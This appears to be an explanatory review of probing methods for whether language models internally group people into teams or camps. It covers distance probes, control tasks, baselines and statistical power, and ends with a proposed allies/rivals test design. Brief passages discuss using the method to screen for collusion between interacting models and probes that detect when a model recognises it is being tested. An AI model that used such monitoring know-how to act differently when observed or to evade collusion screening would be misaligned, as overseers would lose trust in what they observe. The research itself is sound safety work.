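Berg and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in some of their descriptions of the results. They say that mutual information alone cannot distinguish direct interaction from the effects of common input, the model's architecture or structure that the prompt induces, and that other settings will need controls comparable to the one for the trained agents. They describe the language-model effects as modest and attribute the strong test statistics to low variation between seeds. They add that measuring dependence between pairs of activations can miss information that appears only in groups of three or more.

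The paper says the split reflects how the model organises its activations under a particular set of prompts, and that the framing of a prompt is part of what was measured. It presents the language-model experiments as evidence that the method transfers to a new kind of activation, but does not claim to prove that one model contains coalitions in the sense that interacting agents do. It proposes using the method in safety work as a screening tool that could flag cases for causal or behavioural study. The method would not detect collusion or intent on its own.

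The paper also acknowledges that it tested only one small model, one layer, four names and templated prompts, and it calls for tests on larger models, longer exchanges and language models that interact with each other. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the four-name test.

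## Measuring the grouping with trained probes and distances

Berg and colleagues did not train a probe on the four names, and no published study appears to have done so since. A trained probe could predict who belongs with whom from the four activations in a single prompt. Their mutual-information cut cannot do this, and needed 200 prompts to produce one split. But the researcher has to supply the right answers to train a probe, and the probe may learn to predict them from something other than the grouping.

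### Why ask about pairs

The obvious probe takes the activation at one name and predicts "Team Alpha" or "Team Beta". In the standard prompt, it could score perfectly by detecting a trace of the word "Alpha" at both members' names, even if the model doesn't treat Alpha as a team. If Alpha always came first, the probe could do equally well by detecting whether a name is in the first sentence.

Implied teams have no names, such as Alpha, for a probe to predict. The researcher could label Alice and Bob "group 1", but giving that label to Carol and Dave instead would describe the same grouping and reverse every correct answer. A probe for group 1 therefore has to learn the researcher's labeling convention, which is usually order of mention.

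A pairwise probe predicts whether two people are in the same group, and the correct answer doesn't depend on what the groups are called. Labels can still affect the result, because two activations that both contain a trace of "Alpha" will match. But a researcher can train a pairwise probe on prompts with labels and test it on prompts without them, which is impossible with a probe for "Alpha".

A linear classifier that receives two people's activations side by side can't determine whether they are in the same group. If the model marks each name with $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other, teammates have the marks $(+1,+1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and people from different groups have $(+1,-1)$ or $(-1,+1)$. Both sets average to $(0,0)$, so no weighted sum of the two marks can separate them. The squared difference between the marks does separate them, because it is 0 for teammates and 4 for people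 from different groups.

### The distance probe

Distance probes come from research on grammar. As *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) explains, Hewitt and Manning looked in 2019 for a linear projection of word activations in which the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used a version that predicts whether two items are neighbours on a graph that the model has seen only through a random walk. For teams, it would work like this:

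1. Take the activation $h_i$ at each of the four names, at one layer.
2. Project it to a few dimensions with a matrix $W$, which gives $z_i=W^{\top}h_i$.
3. Compute the squared distance between the projected activations for each pair of people.
4. Turn each distance into a probability that the two are in the same group:

$$p_{ij}=\sigma\left(\beta-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

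5. Adjust $W$ and $\beta$ on the training prompts until teammates get high probabilities and other pairs get low ones.
6. Freeze both and score the probe on new prompts.

The number $\beta$ is the squared distance at which the probability is one half. With the marks from the earlier example and $\beta=2$, teammates get a probability of 0.88 and other pairs get 0.12.

Matsutani and colleagues used projections with two dimensions for flat grids and four for a grid that wraps around at its edges. Two groups need only one dimension, and $k$ groups that are equally far apart need $k-1$. Even with two dimensions, a probe on Qwen3-0.6B would have 2,049 trainable parameters, while 200 four-name prompts provide only 1,200 pairs, so a near-perfect fit to the training prompts would mean very little. Matsutani and colleagues trained on 500 samples, but one sample from a 4 × 4 grid contains 120 pairs,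 compared with six in a four-name prompt.

Feng and Steinhardt's results give some reason to expect distance to be meaningful here. They found that the vectors linking people to their attributes lie in a continuous space, and that the distance between two vectors reflects how well the model can distinguish them.

The distance probe applies the same projection to both names, so it can miss a link if Bob's activation encodes "Alice" in a different direction from the one that encodes the name at Alice's own position. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair by $h_i^{\top}Ah_j$, can match one direction to the other. But the full matrix $A$ has more than a million entries in Qwen3-0.6B, which makes it far easier for the probe to memorise its training examples.

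### Chance levels for six pairs

Two teams of two people form six pairs, of which two are on the same team and four are not. A probe that always predicts "different" is therefore right 67% of the time. It would be right 60% of the time for a team of three and a team of two, and 80% for three teams of two. An accuracy of 75% is better than this baseline in the first two designs but worse in the third.

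AUROC here is the chance that a same-team pair scores higher than a different-team pair, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of pairs. Each four-name prompt allows eight such comparisons, with ties counting as half. AUROC is best computed within each prompt and then averaged, because pooling pairs from all prompts also compares distances across texts that may differ in length or wording.

However, a probe can easily score above 0.5 without any information about teams. Suppose the prompt mentions teammates consecutively, and the probe finds only the order of mention, which *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* located in activations. If the probe places the four names at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, each pair of teammates is closer together than three of the four other pairs and tied with the fourth, so the AUROC is 0.875.

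A researcher could instead score whole groupings by choosing, for each prompt, the even split with the smallest total squared distance between teammates. Chance accuracy is then one in three. The probe that uses only the order of mention would still get every prompt right, even though this test sounds stricter.

### Dirichlet energy

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, compared activations with a known graph without training anything. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between linked items:

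$$E=\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

For teams, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if people $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when teammates have similar activations, but it is also low when all four people have similar activations. Park and colleagues point out that identical activations would give an energy of zero, and they repeated the analysis with standardised activations to exclude that case. Matsutani and colleagues divide the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs.

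With two teams of two, the divided version equals half the within-team share of the variance among the four activations, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. The values for the three possible even splits always add up to 1, so the baseline is exactly one third for any prompt. A value below one third means that teammates are closer together than the average pair.

The drawback is that every dimension counts equally. Suppose that name differences add 100 to every pair's squared distance, and that a team mark adds 5 for pairs on different teams. The energy is then $200/620\approx0.323$, barely below one third, even if the mark is completely reliable. A trained projection could discard the name differences and keep the mark. When Park and colleagues gave the days of the week a new order, the largest directions of variation still showed the usual order. Subtracting each name's average activation across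 prompts should help, provided the names rotate through all the roles.

Untrained distances can also do well just because words are close together. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that trained distance probes generally recovered grammatical links much better than distances between raw activations. But the raw distances did equally well in one set of nested sentences, which they attribute to the subject and verb being next to each other. The names in "Alice and Bob" are also nearly next to each other, so a small raw distance between them may not mean that the model represents them as a group.

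### A control task for groupings

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task that has nothing to do with what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this capacity. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

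A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an older language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Selectivity was lower for predicting links between words, which is closer to the team problem. A bilinear probe scored 89.0% on real links and 82.4% on random ones, and a small neural network did slightly better on the random task than on the real one. Shrinking the network's hidden layer and penalising large weights could raise selectivity. Dropout, the usual remedy, randomly disables inputs during training, but it raised selectivity only inconsistently.

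The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task more loosely, as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If each prompt gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels for new prompts, and the control score will be near chance however much the probe can memorise. The labels therefore have to follow a random rule that a probe could learn.

The direct equivalent of this control for teams would assign each name permanently to a "red" or "blue" camp, put two members of each camp in every prompt, and train the probe to predict which pairs share a camp. With only four names, the probe could easily memorise the camps, so it would probably score near 100% on the control and have almost no selectivity, even if it also identified the described teams correctly. More names make memorising harder, but a linear projection of 1,024 dimensions can still sort 100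 distinct vectors into almost any two camps.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raised a similar objection soon after the original proposal, that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would have ranked it as the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the names, and testing it on names absent from training shows whether it relied on memorising them.

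A control based on slots would be more useful for the four-name test. In "Team Alpha consists of ___ and ___. Team Beta consists of ___ and ___", the first two slots always contain teammates, so the slots alone determine the correct grouping. The control assigns each template a random split of its four slots into two pairs, such as first with third in one template and first with fourth in another. If the probe learns these arbitrary pairs as well as the real teams, its score on the real teams may come from memorising slots.

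An even better design makes the slots uninformative about the grouping. Changing the labels in a template such as "Team ___ hired Alice. Team ___ hired Bob. Team ___ hired Carol. Team ___ hired Dave" can produce all three even splits. If each split occurs equally often and the names are shuffled, a rule based on names or slots gives an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that scores higher must be using the words before the names, although it might only be matching "Alpha" to "Alpha".

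### Baselines

The same probe should also run on inputs that lack some of what the model computes.

| Input | What it contains | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian vectors | Nothing about the text | An error in the code or the scoring |
| The model's input embeddings | The names alone | Some names share a team too often |
| An untrained network of the same design | Names and earlier words, mixed by random weights | Word order and co-occurrence give the answer away |
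| A text-only classifier | Features such as the number of words between two names, or whether they share a sentence | Simple features of the wording give the answer away |

Matsutani and colleagues used the Gaussian baseline and got AUROC values of about 0.5, as expected. It is the weakest of the four baselines because activations can beat it if they contain any useful information about the text.

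The untrained network is a more demanding control, but it can understate the problem of neighbouring names. Networks usually start from small random weights, which spread attention fairly evenly over all earlier words, whereas a trained model may have learned to copy information mainly from the previous few.

The text-only classifier is the most important baseline for this test. On the standard Team Alpha prompt, the rule "same sentence, same team" gives an AUROC of 1.0. No probe can do better, so results on that prompt cannot show that the activations contain more than sentence boundaries. The main test should use texts on which the text-only classifier scores close to 0.5.

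### What to hold out

All six pairs from a prompt have to go into the same part of the data, since they share activations. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took the same precaution with activations from a model's step-by-step solutions, keeping everything from one question either in training or in testing. Beyond that, three kinds of held-out material answer different questions:

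- **Unseen names.** No name in the test prompts should appear in training. New combinations of old names are not enough, because the probe may have memorised each name separately.
- **Unseen templates.** The researcher holds out whole sentence patterns. Otherwise the probe can learn which slots go together in each one.
- **Unseen relation verbs.** A probe trained on "works with" and "reports to" should also handle "shares an office with". The test set should include verbs that put two people in one sentence but on opposite sides, such as "competes against".

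Some loss of accuracy on new kinds of text is normal. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes to predict which activations would lead LLaMA 3.1 8B to the right answer when copied into a run without the written steps. The average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of different types. A similar decline in a team probe would suggest that the probe had learned something general along with details of its training texts. Researchers should publish separate scores for names, templates and verbs, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

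### When a failed probe means little

Most of these precautions guard against false positives. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, address the opposite mistake of concluding that information is absent when the test was too weak to find it. They probed six models for gender, race, religion and age. Every probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 when all the sentences contained a demographic marker such as "man" or "woman", but probes on the same models scored between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of the sentences did.

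Their theory explains most of the drop. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples contains the relevant information and the two classes are otherwise easy to separate, the best possible score is approximately

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=\frac12+\frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)}{2}$$

At $\alpha=0.3$ this is 0.755. The limit applies to nonlinear probes as well, since no classifier can recover information that its inputs lack.

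The implied-teams prompt has the same problem, because the activation at the first "Alice" reflects only her name. Suppose the probe gets no useful information from the three pairs that include her. They are one of the two same-team pairs and two of the four different-team pairs, so $\alpha=0.5$ and the best possible AUROC is 0.875. By coincidence, the probe that uses only the order of mention gets the same score.

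The number of test examples sets a second limit. Hai and Li use the standard result that, when the scores are unrelated to the answers, AUROC varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. With 200 test prompts there are 400 same-team and 800 different-team pairs, so $\sigma_0\approx0.018$. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of about 0.54.

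That calculation treats all 1,200 pairs as independent, but they aren't. If the prompts came from ten templates and repeats of a template added no new information, the test would effectively have only 20 same-team and 40 different-team pairs, and the smallest detectable AUROC would rise to about 0.70. The actual threshold is somewhere between the two estimates. Adding new templates will usually improve the test more than adding prompts from existing templates.

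A permutation test can take this into account. The researcher keeps the probe's scores, replaces the correct split in each test template with a random even split of its slots, and recomputes the AUROC. One template allows only three arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than one third, even with thousands of prompts. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least three templates, which allow 27 arrangements.

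Dividing the same data into training and test sets several times doesn't help much either. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise with five different divisions and treated the five results as independent, they got false positives 22% to 37% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Cross-validation also made the scores vary more than the formula predicts, so Hai and Li multiplied $\sigma_0$ by 1.4 for their own tests.

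Selectivity needs even more data because it is a difference between two uncertain scores. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, show that the bound on selectivity's error is twice as wide as the bound for a single score. Since such bounds shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, selectivity needs about four times as many examples to reach the same bound. They recommend a small pilot study to estimate how much data the full comparison needs.

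The simplest check on a null result for implied teams is to run the same probe on labelled teams with the same number of templates. If the probe fails there too, the null result is little evidence about implied teams. The researcher can also add an artificial team mark to the activations and increase its size until the probe detects it. This gives the smallest mark of this kind that the test could have found, which is much more useful to report than "no grouping".

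### Choosing between a probe and the cut

| | Distance probe | Dirichlet energy | Mutual-information cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Correct groupings for training, plus new names and templates for testing | The correct grouping for each prompt | Many varied prompts, with people matched across them by role |
| Can miss | Links that need different projections for the two names, and weak signals in small samples | A reliable mark that is small beside other differences | A mark that is the same in every prompt |
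| Can mistake for a grouping | Shared labels, slots or order of mention | Similarity between neighbouring names | Traces of a neighbour's name or of shared wording |

The cut requires no training on the correct answers, so it is better suited to finding a split that nobody predicted. However, the researcher still has to decide which person in one prompt corresponds to which person in the next, and the roles that Berg and colleagues used for this already depend on the teams.

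If a distance probe worked on new names and templates but the cut found nothing, the model might be giving teammates a mark that never varies. If the cut worked but the distance probe did not, each name may be leaving a trace in the next name's representation, in a direction that the probe's shared projection does not match. A bilinear probe could test that explanation. If the bilinear probe worked only when teammates' names were close together, the cut probably detected which names were near each other rather than which were on the same team.

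## Ruling out keywords, word proximity and prompt length

Berg and colleagues argue that finding the right pairs without team labels rules out keyword matching on those labels. They are right about words such as "Team Alpha", but the result could still depend on other cues.

In the example of implied teams, partners are named in the same sentence, and each pair has its own verbs and its own object, either a report or some data. A program with no information about work could use any of these cues, or the word "separately", to sort the four names.

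Word proximity is the main alternative explanation for the cut. The names change from prompt to prompt, so the split could arise because each name's representation carries a trace of the name before it. Verbs are a less likely cause because a verb either stays the same across prompts or usually affects several names at once. Keywords are a bigger problem for a trained probe, which can learn from verbs and the word "separately" as easily as from names.

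### A map of a grid

The closest precedent is a dispute about words on a grid. Park and colleagues arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", in four rows of four. They generated text by walking around the grid at random, moving one word up, down, left or right at each step and writing down the word they reached. Llama-3.1-8B saw only the resulting string of words.

For each word, the researchers averaged the model's activations after layer 26 over the most recent 50 tokens. They then plotted the 16 averages using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Once the model had read enough text, the averages formed a recognisable grid, or a ring when the researchers had placed the words on a ring instead.

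The model also learned to predict legal next steps. Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring nodes in the graph have similar activations, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph and that this allows it to do the task.

They considered the duller possibility that the model copies a word's earlier neighbours from the text. Suppose a copier is right whenever the current word has appeared before. With $n$ words drawn at random, its expected accuracy after $l$ words is

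$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For 50 words, this formula predicts 87% accuracy after 100 words of text. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly, which also didn't match the formula for a copier that needs two earlier occurrences of a word. But these formulas assume that copying never fails once a word has appeared often enough. A real copying mechanism has to pick out the right earlier words from hundreds of others, so its accuracy could easily rise more slowly.

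### One step of mixing

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the grid in the same model and proposed such a mechanism. It uses two kinds of attention head, the parts of an attention layer that copy information between tokens according to different rules. A previous-token head copies information from the token immediately before. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieves the words that followed them. Together, they predict "bird" after "apple" if "bird" came after "apple" earlier. On a random walk, every word retrieved this way is a legal step.

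The map could then be a by-product. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its grid neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Arditi calls this step neighbour mixing. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before the step and the grid after it. In the model, previous-token heads would do the mixing, because the word before "apple" on a walk is always one of its neighbours. Averaging over many occurrences of "apple" then brings in all its neighbours.

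This account can still explain the ring experiment, even though Park and colleagues built that text from random pairs of neighbours, not from a continuous walk. The second word of each pair still follows a neighbour. The first follows an unrelated word, but unrelated words average out to roughly the same vector for every word, which does not change the plot.

Arditi also switched off heads in the real model, which normally gave about 90% of its probability to legal steps. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, that share fell to about 40%, but the grid was still visible. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, it fell to about 30%, and the grid disappeared. Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, left it at about 85%.

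The surviving grid is good evidence that the model needs more than the map to do the task. The grid's disappearance when previous-token heads are removed is weaker evidence for neighbour mixing than it seems. Any mechanism that inferred the grid would need information about which words had followed which. Previous-token heads supply that information, so removing them would destroy an inferred map as well as one that neighbour mixing produced by accident.

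Single activations provide more direct support. When "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math". When it followed "egg", its activation tended to lie between the averages for "egg" and "math". An activation that represented only a word's place on the grid would not depend on the previous word in this way.

Arditi acknowledges two gaps. First, real attention heads transform what they copy, whereas the formula adds it unchanged. Second, previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many words.

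*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a possible reason for the delay. It analyses a simplified model in which attention averages over all earlier occurrences of related words, such as a word's neighbours. It proves that a word's activations settle as the text gets longer, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the position. Repeated averaging from layer to layer then arranges the settled activations in the shape of the graph. The grid would appear late because the early averages contain few examples. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original grid study.

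The proof assumes the attention pattern. Yang and colleagues checked this pattern on real models and found that it accounted for more than 70% of attention connections. If they are right, copying and mapping are not entirely exclusive explanations, because many rounds of local averaging can build an accurate global map without the model ever inferring a grid.

### Two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that local copying can't be the whole explanation. They placed the same 16 words on both a grid and a ring, then wrote texts that switched between walks on the two graphs in 100-token segments. When the texts contained equal amounts of each walk, PCA showed both graphs, in orthogonal directions. They argue that a copying mechanism would have blended the two into one structure.

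The right angles are no evidence, since PCA always returns perpendicular directions. The argument about blending also fails in a case small enough to calculate. Suppose a text sometimes puts Alice next to Bob and Carol next to Dave, and at other times puts Alice next to Carol and Bob next to Dave. Give each person a random vector and mix in both neighbours:

$$\tilde e_{\text{Alice}}=e_{\text{Alice}}+w_1e_{\text{Bob}}+w_2e_{\text{Carol}}$$

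The other three people follow the same pattern. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the variance along each possible split is proportional to:

- $(1+w_1-w_2)^2$ for Alice and Bob against Carol and Dave;
- $(1-w_1+w_2)^2$ for Alice and Carol against Bob and Dave;
- $(1-w_1-w_2)^2$ for Alice and Dave against Bob and Carol.

With $w_1=0.3$ and $w_2=0.2$, these are 1.21, 0.81 and 0.25. After a single round of neighbour mixing, PCA would show the first pairing on its first axis and the second pairing on its second, at right angles to the first.

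Weak mixing is also enough to explain the measured fit to the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report a normalised Dirichlet energy of 0.785 for short texts and 0.828 for long ones, so the long texts fit slightly worse, although the ring was easier to see in their plots. Both values lie between the 0.40 that Arditi's formula would give on a 16-word ring and the roughly 1.07 that unrelated vectors would score.

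They also found that the model needs more text to commit to the grid than to the ring. They attribute this to a preference for simpler structures, which they say a copier would lack. But a random walk returns to the same word after two steps half the time on the ring and, on average, a third of the time on the grid. A copier would therefore encounter repeated words sooner on the ring, and could learn it faster without any preference for simpler structures.

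Their interventions are stronger evidence. They used 200 pairs of texts, one from each graph, with both texts ending on the same word. They copied the activation at that word from the grid run into the ring run and measured how far the model's predictions shifted from ring neighbours towards grid neighbours.

| Copied after layer | Share of the grid preference recovered | Score for grid neighbours absent from the ring text |
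|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The last column covers words that never appeared next to the final word in the ring text. By layer 26 the copied activation favoured these words, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues take as evidence that the model was not simply replaying steps from the text.

However, these links were new only to the run that received the activation. The run that supplied it had just read a 1,400-word walk on the grid, which crossed each of the 24 links about 58 times on average. That run could have retrieved the neighbours by copying them from the walk, and the patch would then have delivered a finished answer. This is especially likely at layer 30, because only one of the model's 32 layers remains. A better test would use a walk that never crosses one particular link and check whether the patched activation still favours that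 link.

Steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation, had a smaller effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation in ring texts from the average in grid texts. Adding five times this difference to the activation at the final word of new ring texts recovered 0.449 of the grid preference. Random vectors of the same length recovered 0.019, and vectors computed from shuffled labels recovered −0.006. Since one vector worked across 500 new pairs of texts, the activations must contain something general about grid texts.

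It is less clear what the vector encodes. On the grid, words have two to four neighbours and the central words come up more often, while on the ring every word has two neighbours and comes up equally often. The vector could partly encode these differences. It also had much less effect on neighbours that the text had never shown. Comparing two rings with the same words in different orders would remove the differences in frequency and number of neighbours.

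Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the model's map of the grid affects its predictions. Removing the three directions that best captured the grid reduced the probability on legal steps from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off the 32 strongest copying heads reduced it to 28%, and removing the three map directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. The map directions therefore seem to contribute to the model's predictions.

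The random directions are a lenient control because the three map directions contain much of the variation between words, while three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none. Removing the map may therefore have damaged the model's information about which word it was reading. Ransome also found that moving the same words to different grid positions changed the directions that held the map, as neighbour mixing would predict.

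These studies make it likely that the mixed information is useful to the model, but none of them found a structure that mixing adjacent words could not have produced. The map may be of little use outside next-step prediction, since Lepori and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models have trouble applying it.

### From the grid to four names

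The four-name prompts differ from the walks in two ways. Each name occurs only once or twice, so there is little repetition to average over. Also, in "Alice and Bob", the token before "Bob" is "and", so a previous-token head would have to copy Alice's trace to "and" before a head in a later layer could copy it to "Bob".

In the Team Alpha prompt, the same relay takes about six steps from Bob to Carol, through the full stop and the words "Team Beta consists of". If each step kept half of the trace, Bob's activation would contain 25% of Alice's signal and Carol's would contain about 1.6% of Bob's. Links within a team would then be about 16 times as strong as the link between neighbouring teams, even if the model didn't represent teams at all. The model has enough layers for both relays by layer 14. Real heads can also attend further back in one step, so the numbers only illustrate how steeply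 the effect can fall with distance.

A direct test would be to switch off the strongest previous-token heads in Qwen3-0.6B and run the cut again. If the split remained, those heads would not be the cause. If it disappeared, the result would be ambiguous, as on the grid, because a model also needs to know which words came together to understand the sentence.

Spacing the names evenly would weaken neighbour mixing, but teammates would still share a clause. That is a separate problem because *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that models partly use clause position to retrieve facts.

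### When a probe learns the format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a study of probes meant to detect when a model is being tested, shows how to separate a surface cue from the property of interest. Benchmark questions differ from everyday chat messages in layout as well as purpose, since they often have lettered answer options, so the study varied purpose and layout independently.

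The study took benchmark questions from standard collections and chat messages from real users, and used a language model to rewrite some of the chat messages as benchmark questions. It used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in a free-form layout. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as a test.

| Training data | Tests, benchmark layout | Tests, free-form | Ordinary use, free-form | Ordinary use, benchmark layout |
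|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe would have looked excellent if tested only on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on. It was wrong almost every time on the other two kinds because it had learned to rely on layout. Rewriting chat messages in a formal academic style, without changing the layout, caused it to misclassify about 0% of them.

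The language model that rewrote the chats sometimes filled in answers along with the questions, which hid part of the problem. The first probe classified 55–70% of the rewritten chats as tests before the researcher removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards.

The second probe's success is less certain than the first one's failure. The second probe was trained and evaluated on prompts from the same four sources, and all the free-form tests came from one dialogue benchmark. The probe could have learned to recognise that benchmark instead of the general idea of a test. Evaluating it on prompts from a new source would show which it learned.

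For teams, this means training a probe on prompts in which people mentioned in the same sentence are no more likely to be teammates than people mentioned in different sentences, and testing it on texts by a different author.

### When a probe learns alarming words

Keyword matching raises the same kind of problem as layout. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how much better a probe can do than keyword matching. The probes detected harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had found that simple word counts did as well as such probes, which suggested that the probes mainly detected trigger words.

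Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. When testing the probe on a group of prompts, Tsatsos kept both the safe and unsafe versions out of training, so the probe could not rely on having seen the words they share.

The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of letters, reached 0.728, so the probes evidently picked up more than it did. But 0.728 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the test still contained some useful keywords, even though it was designed to keep keywords from helping.

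The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, another collection, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, so they had partly learned how a harmful request sounds.

A team probe might handle "works with" and "competes against" correctly but still wrongly label two people as teammates because they have a friendly conversation. A useful test set would include polite opponents and quarrelling teammates.

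### Matching the length

Berg and colleagues attribute the higher total dependence in their two-team results to longer prompts. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) used a control that could test such explanations.

The study asked how worked examples at the start of a prompt change a model's activations. Adding examples makes a prompt five to eight times as long, so Ovcharov replaced them with random tokens of the same total length. The measure was one minus the cosine similarity between activations with and without the added text, where cosine similarity compares only their directions. Subtracting the shift due to random text leaves an estimate of what the examples themselves contributed:

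$$\Delta_{\text{content}}=\text{shift}_{\text{examples}}-\text{shift}_{\text{random}}$$

In Llama 3.3 70B, the total shift was 0.319, and random text alone caused a shift of 0.252, or 79% of the total. In Qwen3 32B, random text accounted for only 11%. The abstract gives a range of 40% to 79%, but only three of the 12 models in the results reach 40%. The share of an apparent effect that comes from length varies widely between models, so researchers have to measure it in the model they are studying.

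The correction also changed the conclusion. The total shift hardly predicted how much examples helped a model classify news stories, with a correlation of 0.20, but the corrected shift had a rank correlation of 0.65 with that benefit. The 0.65 figure comes from only ten models, and leaving out one of them reduces it to 0.50.

Ovcharov notes that random tokens differ from real examples in more than length, since they have no grammar and are much less predictable. Distances based on cosine similarity also aren't additive, so the subtraction only approximately isolates the content.

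A fixed neutral passage before the one-team description, such as two sentences about the weather, is a better control for the mutual-information test than random text. If every prompt began with different random tokens, the model's representations of all four names would vary with those tokens, creating the shared variation that the control is supposed to measure.

Total prompt length is unlikely to explain which people the cut puts together, since all four names are in the same prompt. But the distances between names can make some pairings more likely, so two prompts of equal length still need to be matched for the number of tokens between each pair of names.

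### Allies and rivals

The design below is a proposal that no published study appears to have tried. It starts from two sentences, "Alice and Bob are allies" and "Alice and Bob are rivals", which have the same names in the same order, the same distance apart, and differ only in the relationship they describe.

These sentences don't work as they stand, because the relationship comes after the names. The second sentence also tells us that Alice is not with Bob, but not whom she is with. A text about two camps can solve both problems if it goes round the whole group and ends with a roll-call:

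"Everyone belongs to one of two camps. Alice and Bob are allies. Bob and Carol are rivals. Carol and Dave are allies. Dave and Alice are rivals. Present today: Carol, Alice, Dave, Bob."

The researcher reads the activations at the names in the roll-call, and the order of those names changes from prompt to prompt. In the description, each person appears twice and shares a sentence with two others. Changing only the words "allies" and "rivals" produces three versions, each with a different correct grouping.

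| Explanation | Allies, rivals, allies, rivals | Rivals, allies, rivals, allies | Rivals in all four sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | No consistent split | No consistent split | No consistent split |
| Proximity alone | Alice with Bob, or Alice with Dave | The same split as in the first version | The same split as in the first version |
| "Allies" links the two names in its sentence | Alice, Bob / Carol, Dave | Alice, Dave / Bob, Carol | No consistent split |
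| Grouping | Alice, Bob / Carol, Dave | Alice, Dave / Bob, Carol | Alice, Carol / Bob, Dave |

Keywords alone can't separate the four people into groups, because each person appears with the same relationship words. The first two versions contain the same words, so a classifier that ignores word order must give the same answer for both. Proximity alone can separate the people into groups, but the groups must be the same in every version because the names stay in the same positions.

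The versions also cover every combination of word proximity and group membership. Alice and Bob share a sentence as allies in the first version and as rivals in the second. Alice and Carol never share a sentence, but are in opposite camps in the first two versions and in the same camp in the third.

The third version doesn't describe anyone as allied. The reader has to infer that Alice and Carol are on the same side because both are rivals of Bob and there are only two camps. A split with Alice and Carol on one side and Bob and Dave on the other would be hard to explain with a rule that links two names whenever "allies" appears beside them.

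A distance probe suits this test better than the mutual-information cut, which would miss markers of camp membership that flip for all four people at once. The researcher should train the probe on other texts so it can't memorize the three versions.

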